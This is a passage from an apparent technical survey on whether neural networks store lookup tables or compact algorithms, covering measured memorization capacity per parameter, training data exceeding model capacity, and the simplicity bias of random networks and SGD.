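Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people instead of random tokens, which are an odd thing to store. Each person had a randomly chosen name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and English sentences stated these facts in varied wording. The facts about each person, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. Including names, the facts about a million people contain about 55 million bits. They counted only the tokens that carry facts, since stock phrases such as "was born on" are the same for everyone.

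When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With only 100 appearances, the peak fell to about 1 bit. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. This reduced the model's capacity for facts in the remaining eighth, which appeared 100 times each, by a factor of 20. When a special token was put in front of these useful biographies, capacity fell only by a factor of 2.

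Allen-Zhu and Li also tested quantization, which means rounding the trained weights to fewer bits. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, so a network can hold 2 bits of facts in every 8-bit weight, a quarter of the maximum. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half, but only if the biographies had varied wording. When each person had a single fixed text, the models stored nearly as many bits per parameter but could answer almost no questions about people outside the further training. Two networks can therefore store the same facts at about the same density, but in forms that differ greatly in how far other computations can use them. A count of bits does not distinguish between these forms, which is one more reason for caution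 about premise 5.

### The smallest network that holds N facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, turned the question around and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could store N random facts without error. Each fact was a triple such as (Paris, capital of, France). Given the first two parts, the model had to rank the correct third part above all others. The researchers searched widely for good training settings and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The minimum width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts, and followed

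d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

The number of facts a network can store therefore grows exponentially with its width. Basareh and colleagues contrast this with earlier reports that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Their result seems to undermine any fixed number of bits per parameter, because at the largest size the attention and feed-forward layers have 4,617 weights, while the facts come to about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits per weight.

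A 16-bit weight cannot hold 152 bits. The extra capacity is in the embedding table, which gives every entity its own row of d weights and accounts for 99 percent of all parameters at that size. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. A constant rate also explains the logarithm. With n entities and three relations, each entity is the subject of three facts of log₂ n bits each and has d weights of its own, so d must grow in proportion to log n to keep the number of bits per weight constant.

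Another of their experiments allows a check on this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the data from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which made the embedding table much shorter. The minimum width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the networks stored 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the last, where the embedding table holds only about a quarter of the weights. So the rate hardly depends on where the weights are, as long as training is thorough.

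The same experiments bear on step 4 of the compactness argument. Some datasets had a pattern, in which either every fact also held in reverse or one relation was a combination of the other two. With 360 or more facts, networks could learn these datasets at a smaller width than random facts required. Networks short of room evidently used the pattern instead of storing every answer. But this happened only after a full search over training settings, including weight decay. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, patterned facts needed the same width as random ones. Limited room favors sharing computation between inputs, but training may still fail to produce it.

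### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits comes from what researchers count as stored. Morris and colleagues add up partial savings and take the maximum over all datasets, including ones far too large to store completely. Basareh and colleagues stop at the first dataset that the network cannot recall perfectly. Results from Tan and colleagues show that the total stored can keep rising after perfect recall fails. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen language model. It stored 93 percent of the content of 1,600 random sequences, or 1.9 bits per trainable weight. With 3,200 sequences, it stored only 54 percent of the content, but this came to 2.2 bits per weight.

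The tasks also differ. The models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had to learn English sentence patterns and the spelling of names along with the facts, and each fact appeared a limited number of times. The placement of weights can also affect how much they store. Tan and colleagues found that adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 bits per weight when placed in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and 2.03 in attention layers, which move information between tokens.

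An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight, because the frozen network's outputs were so small that the model could never become confident in any token. With one extra trainable number to rescale those outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight. The first figure was therefore not evidence that an adapter needs a trained network to build on. A low measurement may reflect an incidental obstacle like this one rather than a lack of capacity.

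In theory, a network can store far more than any of these figures. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can store N facts with a number of parameters that grows only about as fast as √N. But storing N yes-or-no answers in √N weights takes about √N bits per weight. A million answers in a thousand weights would take a thousand bits per weight, and real weights usually have 32 or fewer. An actual network can store at most as many bits as its weights contain, and measured capacity is the part of that limit that training uses. For long training on data that appear many times, 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a fair range.

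### What happens when text exceeds capacity

Real text has patterns, so a model can predict it without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the right number. It might have stored the answer, or it might be able to do the arithmetic. To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. What they call *unintended memorization* of a text x is, in effect,

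max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)),

the number of bits by which the trained model encodes x more briefly than the reference model does. The rest of what the model has gained from its training data counts as generalization. As references they used a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset and, separately, the model that predicted the evaluation text best.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. Unintended memorization rose with the size of the training set until it neared the capacity measured on random text, then fell. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the training data approached capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because the error falls, rises and falls again. Morris and colleagues also use the term grokking, though the change comes with more data rather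 than longer training.

One explanation they offer is that a model with no room left for individual examples has to share information between them. Hubinger and colleagues expected limited capacity to have this effect. The turn also comes at the point expected from the measured capacity, which fits the explanation. But larger datasets also show patterns more clearly, which would improve predictions in any case. Networks can also generalize without running out of room, since the image networks in the random-label experiments did well on new images with most of their capacity unused.

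Part of the fall in memorization comes from the formula used to measure it. The formula gives zero if the reference model predicts a text better than the trained model does, even if the trained model has stored some of the text's details. On large datasets, a small model predicts most texts worse than a strong reference model does.

A test that does not use a reference model supports the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether they continued it word for word. Models trained on very small datasets always did. With larger datasets, the success rate fell until it was nearly the same as for sequences outside the training data, so it was no longer evidence of storage.

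A model can still memorize some sequences when its training data exceeds its capacity. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on 65,536 sequences of mostly English text, which was more than it could hold. Of the twenty sequences it memorized most, seventeen contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. It could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. Patterns common in English are little help with such text, and the model used some of its capacity to store it.

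### Which networks are past their capacity?

Training is *capacity-limited* when the answers in the data hold more bits than the network can be trained to store. A network that does well on all of them must then get part of its success from computation shared across inputs. An overparameterized network may have room to store every answer, so this argument for compactness may not apply to it.

The networks in the random-label experiments are overparameterized. Zhang and colleagues give the small Inception network 1,649,402 parameters, which could store 5.9 million bits at 3.6 bits each. CIFAR10's random labels contain 50,000 × log₂(10), or 166,000 bits, so the network could store about 36 times as much. The 3.6-bit rate comes from transformers trained on text, and a convolutional network may have a different one. Song and Ye (2026) measured a lower rate of 0.785 bits per parameter in small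 transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Even at that rate, the labels would fill only about an eighth of the network's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, filling the network would take the labels of about 1.8 million images.

Language models are trained on more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits. If each token held just one bit that no rule could predict, the training text would exceed this capacity about 500 times. Even if the model could use all 16 bits of every weight, it would store only 128 billion bits, which is still more than a hundred times too small.

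The margin is much narrower for the largest open-weight models of 2026, whose weights anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, and a smaller Flash model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the Flash model's successor, which was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. For comparison, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the figures for a small model that Alibaba released in 2025.

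| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Excess at one bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 29 billion bits | 520 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 36 trillion | 110 billion bits | 330 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 1.0 trillion bits | 31 times |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 2.7 trillion bits | 17 times |
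| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 5.8 trillion bits | 6 times |

The models from Alibaba and DeepSeek are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is still right to count all its parameters, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture of 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using less than a tenth of its parameters at a time. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 196 billion of the parameters belong to Engram, a separate memory module deliberately built around large lookup tables.

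For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is probably too high. Most of its weights have only 4 bits, so memorized data would have to fill 90 percent of them. At 2 bits per parameter, the training data would exceed the model's capacity by a factor of 10 instead of 6. With either estimate, whether the data exceed capacity depends on how much unpredictable content a token has. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Pro model could store everything if that content were below 0.17 bits per token. Shieber's rate of one bit per character suggests several bits for a typical token, but web text contains many copies and near-copies, which add tokens without adding much to store. The training data of the largest models probably still exceed their capacity, but by a factor far smaller than 500.

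### What a full network can still store

Language models do not predict every training token correctly, so we measure how much they improve on a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency. Suppose Llama 3 8B saves one bit per token compared with this baseline, which is a low estimate. Over 15 trillion training tokens, it saves 15 trillion bits. Separately stored answers could supply at most 29 billion of these, or 0.2 percent, so the rest must come from patterns that recur across the text.

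These regularities can be very shallow. A table entry recording that "United States of" usually precedes "America" saves bits every time the phrase occurs, so a short table of common phrases can save a great deal over trillions of tokens. The inputs that match an entry share only their last few words. Once the training data exceeds the network's capacity, step 4 holds for the data as a whole, but a table like this would satisfy it, and so would a grammar or a world model. How much a network has to store depends on the redundancy of the data, and a size limit does not determine which regularities the network uses.

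A network too small to store its training data can still hold an enormous number of separate answers, and these may include everything a particular test covers. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits per parameter, can store more facts than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. At Shieber's rate of about five bits per word, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 5.8 trillion bits would be enough for more than a trillion words, over 200 times the length of English Wikipedia.

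Real models use some of this capacity. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book when given its opening words. It also reports that larger models need fewer presentations to memorize a sequence, and that sufficiently large ones need only one. So a network may still store a fact that is rare in its training data.

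Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning tasks. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. We would expect these results if such facts take up room in the weights.

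It is unknown how much of a language model's capacity goes to separate answers of this kind. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because structured knowledge crowds them out. The claim does not rest on measurement, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li obtained, unless the difference arose because their models had little else to learn.

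## Do most settings of a network's weights give simple functions?

A network large enough to act as a lookup table may still be unlikely to become one. Suppose very few settings of its weights make it act as a table, while a great many make it follow some simple rule. If a simple rule fits the training data, a search for weights that fit the data would then usually find such a rule, even if the search method itself is not biased toward simple rules.

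Researchers study this by drawing all of a network's weights at random, without training, and recording which function the network computes. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the weights to the resulting function. Many settings can give the same function. The network's *prior*, P(f), is the probability that a random draw gives the function f.

### A limit on how common a complex function can be

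*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives the theoretical case that P(f) favors simple functions. Its argument covers any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs. For a network, the input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function the network computes with those weights.

A short program can run through every setting of the weights, to some fixed precision, and list the resulting functions with their probabilities. It can then give each function a codeword, with shorter words for commoner functions. An efficient code needs about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits for f, so a function that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets an 11-bit word. The program and the codeword together describe f completely. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) therefore can't exceed their combined length:

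K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

The constant c covers the length of the program, which is the same for every f. A function that turns up often must have a short description, because frequent functions can be given short codes.

K cannot be computed, so researchers work with a different formula:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, such as the size of a compressed file, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that neural networks meet the conditions for this bound. The map must have a short description, and it does, since it consists of putting the weights into the network and evaluating it on every input. There must be many possible functions and far more weight settings than functions,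 and the map must be nonlinear. The outputs must also not be mostly pseudorandom strings, which look patternless although a short program generates them, because K̃ would be high for such strings even though K is low.

Dingle and colleagues showed that the condition on the map matters. A map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix, which has no short description, gave some outputs far more often than others, but the common ones were not especially simple. When the matrix did have a short description, the common outputs were simple.

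Only the inequality with the true K is proved, and it contains an unknown constant. Dingle and colleagues call the version with K̃ an ansatz, an educated guess judged by how well it works. It worked well for RNA folding, for a model of daily biological rhythms and for a financial trading model. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) add in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the proof applies only when K(f) is large enough, and that nobody fully understands why the formula works so well in small systems.

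The bound also doesn't imply that a network has any bias. A network could have 2¹²⁸ possible functions, all equally likely. Each would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸, which satisfies the bound because none needs much more than 128 bits to describe. The bound implies only that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones are simple. A simple function can still be rare, but *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Such inputs are scarce, so a random draw seldom produces one of these outputs.

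### Random networks with seven inputs

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether networks are biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough to sample thoroughly, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be set in 128 ways, so a string of 128 answers describes the network's function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could express almost all of them.

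They scored each string by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a standard method of file compression. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. A repetitive string gives a few long words and a patternless one gives many short ones. For a string of n bits the score is

K̃ = log₂(n) × (number of words),

with the number of words averaged over a forward and a backward reading. Each word therefore adds 7 to the score of a 128-bit string. A constant string has a score of 7 by definition, and one that alternates between 0 and 1 has a score of 21. The score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, but Valle Pérez and colleagues say this makes a negligible difference for a simple order such as counting upward in binary.

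In 10⁸ random draws, every function that turned up often had a low score. The size of the shortest logical formula found for a function also correlated with its probability, as did measures of how easily a change of input changes the output. The distribution from which the weights came made little difference. When the researchers ranked functions by frequency, the r-th commonest had a probability close to

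P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1 / (89r).

The most common function thus made up about 1 percent of all draws, compared with a fraction of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because even their largest sample, of 10¹⁰ draws, is too small to measure the probabilities of functions much rarer than one in 10¹⁰.

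A convolutional network that sorted 1,000 CIFAR10 images into two groups showed a similar pattern. The researchers could not count repeated functions for this network, so they estimated probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that random networks approach as they get wider. Labelings with high estimated probability were simple by the measure Arpit and colleagues had used, because a tiny change to an image seldom changed its label.

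### How simple is a typical draw?

By the formula for P(r), the hundred million most common functions account for only about 21 percent of draws. The other 79 percent give functions so rare that most would not appear twice in a sample of 10⁸. So although the most common functions are very simple, a typical draw gives some other function.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this directly by adding up P(f) over all functions of the same complexity. The sum, P(K), is the probability that randomly drawn weights give a function of complexity K. They used the same seven-input problem with a network of ten 40-unit layers, and again took 10⁸ samples. For a standard network, P(K) varied little with K.

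The flatness arises because the number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two cancel. For example, there are about 2²⁰ functions with a complexity of 20 bits, each with a probability proportional to 2⁻²⁰, and about 2¹⁰⁰ functions with a complexity of 100 bits, each with a probability proportional to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A random draw is therefore about as likely to land in one group as in the other.

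If P(K) were exactly flat, half of all random draws of the weights would give functions in the upper half of the complexity range. In that sense, most settings of the weights do not give simple functions. But picking functions at random instead of weights would almost never give one noticeably simpler than the maximum, since only about one function in 2¹⁰⁰ is 100 bits simpler. A flat prior gives simple functions a real chance, and training data can then narrow the choice to a simple function by ruling out those that don't fit.

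### What happens when the bias is weaker

A network with this prior might still generalize well for some other reason. To test whether the prior was the reason, Mingard, Rees and colleagues needed to change it without changing the size of the network. In most networks, each unit applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Drawing larger weights barely changes the prior of a ReLU network. But if the units use tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, large enough weights put the network in a *chaotic regime*, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated answers.

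The researchers compared tanh networks whose weights had a standard deviation, adjusted for layer width, of either 1 or 8. With a standard deviation of 1, the networks had almost the same prior over functions as ReLU networks. At 8, they still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but complex functions are so much more numerous that nearly all random draws were complex.

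They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit any such training set, and choosing among them at random does no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, the networks with small weights made far fewer errors than those with large weights. The networks with small weights usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with large weights usually learned a more complex one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

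Mingard, Rees and colleagues also discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. This helped the learner that chose at random. It made little difference to the networks with small weights when the limit was at or above the target's complexity, because those networks could compute complex functions but rarely did. This helps to explain how the networks of Zhang and colleagues could fit random labels and still do well on real ones.

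There is a possible objection to the comparison. Large starting weights can disrupt training in ways that have nothing to do with the prior. The researchers therefore predicted the outcome without training anything. If a function gives a wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs, it fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this by P(K), with ε taken from the most accurate functions they found at each complexity, gave

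P(K after training) ∝ P(K) (1 − ε(K))^m.

For both kinds of network, the predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that the trained networks learned. The prior and the data were enough to explain most of the result in this small problem, but this doesn't show whether gradient training preserves the prior in general.

The 2023 preprint of this work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describes similar tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR10 images. Larger starting weights and more layers pushed tanh networks further into the chaotic regime, and errors on new images rose. The researchers could not calculate the predictions for these larger problems or make the bias toward simplicity much stronger than in ordinary networks.

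### Functions that are simple because they hardly vary

These results support premise 3 of the compactness argument only if "simple" means that a function has a description shorter than its lookup table. Part of the bias does not support the premise, because it favors functions that give nearly the same output for every input.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved this for the *perceptron*, the simplest neural network, which answers 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of inputs, out of 2ⁿ, that get the answer 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the signs of the others, then

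P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

The two-input case shows why. Suppose the first weight is larger in size than the second. If both weights are positive, the inputs 10, 01 and 11 all get the answer 1, so t = 3. If only the first is positive, 10 and 11 get the answer 1, so t = 2. If only the second is positive, only 01 does, so t = 1. If both are negative, t = 0. These four combinations of signs are equally likely, so t is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The general proof extends this result to any number of inputs.

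With seven inputs, the function that always answers 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸, and t would nearly always be close to 64. Unlike the coding argument, this proof shows that a bias exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also proved that in very wide networks, the bias toward nearly constant functions gets stronger with each added ReLU layer.

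Nearly constant functions are simple by every measure in these experiments, but they also have short lookup tables. If only three of 128 answers are 1, the table only has to record which three, which takes about 20 bits. A bias toward low entropy therefore shortens the table as well as the function's description, so it doesn't change the comparison in premise 3.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found some bias among functions with the same t, which is the kind of bias that matters for the compactness argument. For instance, among perceptron functions with exactly 64 ones, regular patterns such as 0101… were among the more probable. This bias was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution than when they came from a bell curve, although the distribution of t was the same for both.

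Results from Valle Pérez and colleagues allow a stricter test, because they include tasks with two classes of about equal size, where low entropy is no help. The researchers took 10,000 images from each of three collections and gave one label to the first five classes and another to the rest. They estimated P(S), the probability that a network with random weights labels all 10,000 training images correctly, and used it to put a limit on the average error ε of such networks on new images. With m images and confidence 1 − δ,

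−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

P(S) can also be converted to a length in bits. If random networks are listed in numbered order, the number of the first one that fits takes about log₂(1/P(S)) bits to write down. The networks serve the same purpose as the random hash functions in Rosch and Ziegler's compressed tables. The table below gives these lengths, calculated from the published error limits. For comparison, a lookup table of the labels would take about 10,000 bits.

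| Images | Convolutional network (bits) | Fully connected network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,050 | 2,650 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2,750 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 9,550 | 10,500 |

For digits and clothing, the description is less than a third as long as the table, even though the classes are balanced. This is good evidence for a bias that goes beyond low entropy. For the CIFAR10 photographs, the description saves almost nothing, and in one of the two cases it is longer than the table. Two methods of estimating the probabilities behind these figures differed by up to about 10 percent, so neither CIFAR10 figure can be distinguished from the table's length of 10,000.

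The same estimates fell steeply when the researchers replaced some of the true labels with random ones. Weights that fit true labels are much more common than weights that fit random labels, and the opening argument of this section depends on that difference. But the short descriptions are of random networks that happen to fit. A list of 2²⁰⁵⁰ networks is too long for anyone to search, and a network trained in the usual way may not be on it.

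### Outputs and mechanisms

Lempel-Ziv complexity is computed from a network's list of answers, so it doesn't show how the network arrived at them. The network with two hidden layers in the seven-input experiments has about 2,000 weights, or 64,000 bits at 32 bits each, which is 500 times the 128 bits needed to store an answer for every input. It might produce the alternating string by reading its last input bit, or by storing 128 separate answers that happen to alternate. P(f) adds up the probabilities of both. Most of the weight settings that give this string may well work by reading the last bit, but the experiments did not test this.

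Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof that functions a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large region of a wide network's weight space. This comes closer to measuring the mechanism, because it judges a function's simplicity by the size of a network that can compute it rather than by the regularity of its outputs. The proof does not show that the wide network works in the same way as the narrow one.

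Lempel-Ziv complexity also fails for short programs with irregular output, because it scores that output as complex. Dingle and colleagues give the example of the digits of π. A few lines of code produce them, but they contain no repeated patterns to compress, so they get nearly the same score as coin flips. Pseudorandom number generators are designed to produce this kind of output from a short program.

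A planner's outputs could also have a Lempel-Ziv score close to that of noise. For example, the best moves in a million chess positions, written out in a row, would show few repeated patterns, although a chess program of moderate length could generate them. The same could be true of a physics simulator whose results are very sensitive to the starting conditions.

Random networks seem to rarely compute functions with short programs and irregular answers, so the problem is not only in the measure. If random networks often computed the same pseudorandom function, Valle Pérez and colleagues would have found a function with both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score, but they found none. The prior seems to favor functions whose answers are regular, and it may offer no more help with a short program that gives irregular answers than it does with noise. The seven-input problem is too small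 to settle this, since no planner or pseudorandom generator of any interest fits into fewer than 128 bits.

### The choice of architecture

The network affects only the constants in the bound. Replacing ReLU with tanh changes a few characters in the program that evaluates a network, so the coding argument applies equally to both. But the tanh experiments showed that their priors can be very different.

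In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed these differences. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points and scored the pattern of outputs in three ways: by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, by how rapidly it oscillates and by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it. The three scores agreed closely. ReLU networks gave simple patterns at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as layers were added or the weights got larger. Width had no effect. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, are both standard in modern networks, and both kept complexity down. Gating, in which a network multiplies its internal values by one another, raised complexity.

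Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward slow oscillations over fast ones. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless on new inputs. They conclude that neural networks are not inherently biased toward simplicity, and suggest that engineers came to prefer components like ReLU because these suit the patterns in real data.

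One of their experiments shows how the usual bias can hurt performance on new examples. The networks had to add up several whole numbers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by M and answer according to the size of the remainder. A one-line program can do this for any M, but with a smaller M the answer flips more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could reach perfect accuracy on the training examples but failed on new ones. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted the strength of the networks' bias.

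Here the shortest program is plainly different from the function that a standard network is biased toward. Parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd) is another well-known example. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on such tasks, including an experiment in which transformers failed to learn from noisy data because of their extreme bias toward simple functions.

A bias toward simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong one. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits next to a colored band, where either the digit or the color was enough to predict the label. Networks with the strongest bias toward simplicity relied on the color, while those with a moderate bias were better at recognizing the digits. This bears on premise 5 because the preference for simple functions led networks away from the more elaborate structure that an observer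 might have inferred from good performance.

The findings carry over to language models to some extent. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible, and changing the type of unit affected them much as it had affected the small networks. But a compressible sequence from an untrained model may just repeat itself, so compressibility doesn't show that the model is computing something by a short algorithm.

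### Is the preference for simplicity objective?

Mingard, Rees and colleagues compare the prior of a neural network to *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all computer programs that fit the data so far, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. No computer can carry it out in full. In the preprint, the researchers leave open whether the resemblance is superficial or deep.

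In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that appealing to simplicity helps, because any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which probable things have short codewords. Every learning method, including those that fail, therefore prefers what is simple in some code. Saying that networks favor simplicity is informative only if one particular code has a special status.

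Kolmogorov complexity provides one only up to a constant, because changing the programming language can change a string's complexity by up to that amount. The constant depends on the two languages and has no upper limit. We can make the complexity of any single string as low or as high as we like by choosing the language. For strings of only 128 bits, the constant can easily be larger than the differences that the experiments measured.

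Sterkenburg also questions what simplicity contributes to Solomonoff's method. The method's main guarantee is that it eventually predicts any computable pattern, which it does because it gives some weight to every program. No method that real computers can run has this guarantee. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between random networks and a popular compression algorithm is interesting and possibly significant, but writes that treating the networks' prior as a proxy for a universal one "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". The better question is which kinds of data suit networks' bias.

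Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff's approach but concede the point about language. They illustrate it with the functions f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic starts again from 0 after 18. Both functions return 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, but at 0, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9. Given only the first three values, nearly everyone would guess f₁. Yet the two functions belong to equally small families, of 361 functions each, and those three values don't favor either family.

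Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with *accessibility*. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it using everything the learner already has, such as software libraries and stored data. Nobody would write down f₂ before seeing the three examples, because its coefficients were chosen to fit them. They prove that a version of Solomonoff induction with access to the learner's information does almost as well as any rival, unless the rival's code contains further information about the data being predicted. This justifies preferring short programs without treating one language as the right one.

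The theorem is about an ideal predictor, and the case for applying it to real networks is much weaker. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the experiments on random networks as some indication of a similar bias, but say it is not yet known whether weight space favors all short programs. Most of the evidence comes from networks that pass each input through a fixed number of layers. Networks that can loop are closer to general computers, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the size of their weights may matter in a different way.

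Premise 3 can hold despite Sterkenburg's criticism. It requires only that the function have a description shorter than its lookup table in one code that was fixed before anyone looked at the network. Any code will do, because in every code only a tiny fraction of functions have descriptions much shorter than their tables, so a function that has one contains a real regularity. The choice of code matters more for premise 5, because it determines what kind of regularity a short description reveals. A function with a short description in a programming language might be a planner, while one with a short description in the Lempel-Ziv code has answers that repeat, which a network can produce with very little machinery.

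## Does gradient training keep this bias, or supply its own?

Training a large network starts from a single random draw of weights and changes them step by step to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The usual method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), computes each step from a small batch of examples. This differs from drawing weights at random until some draw fits the data, and the prior P(f) describes only where training starts. Even if simple functions take up most of the weight space that fits the data, training could still always end in a small region of complicated ones. It could also favor functions even simpler than a random draw would give.

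### Comparing training with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for the same function. Suppose someone redraws a network's weights until it fits a training set S. For any function f that fits S, the chance of ending up with f is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the chance that a single draw fits. P(S) is the same for every f, so a function that was a thousand times commoner than another before the data came in is still a thousand times commoner afterwards. The B stands for Bayesian, because this is Bayes' rule applied to the prior. The second probability, P_SGD(f | S), is the share of training runs that end in f, and it depends on how many starting points lead there. The prior is informative about trained networks only if the two probabilities are close.

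In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images. Training stopped once the network got every training image right. The researchers recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated this 100-bit string as the function it had learned. They did this a million times from different starting weights. For the Bayesian comparison, they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, the same stand-in for random networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used.

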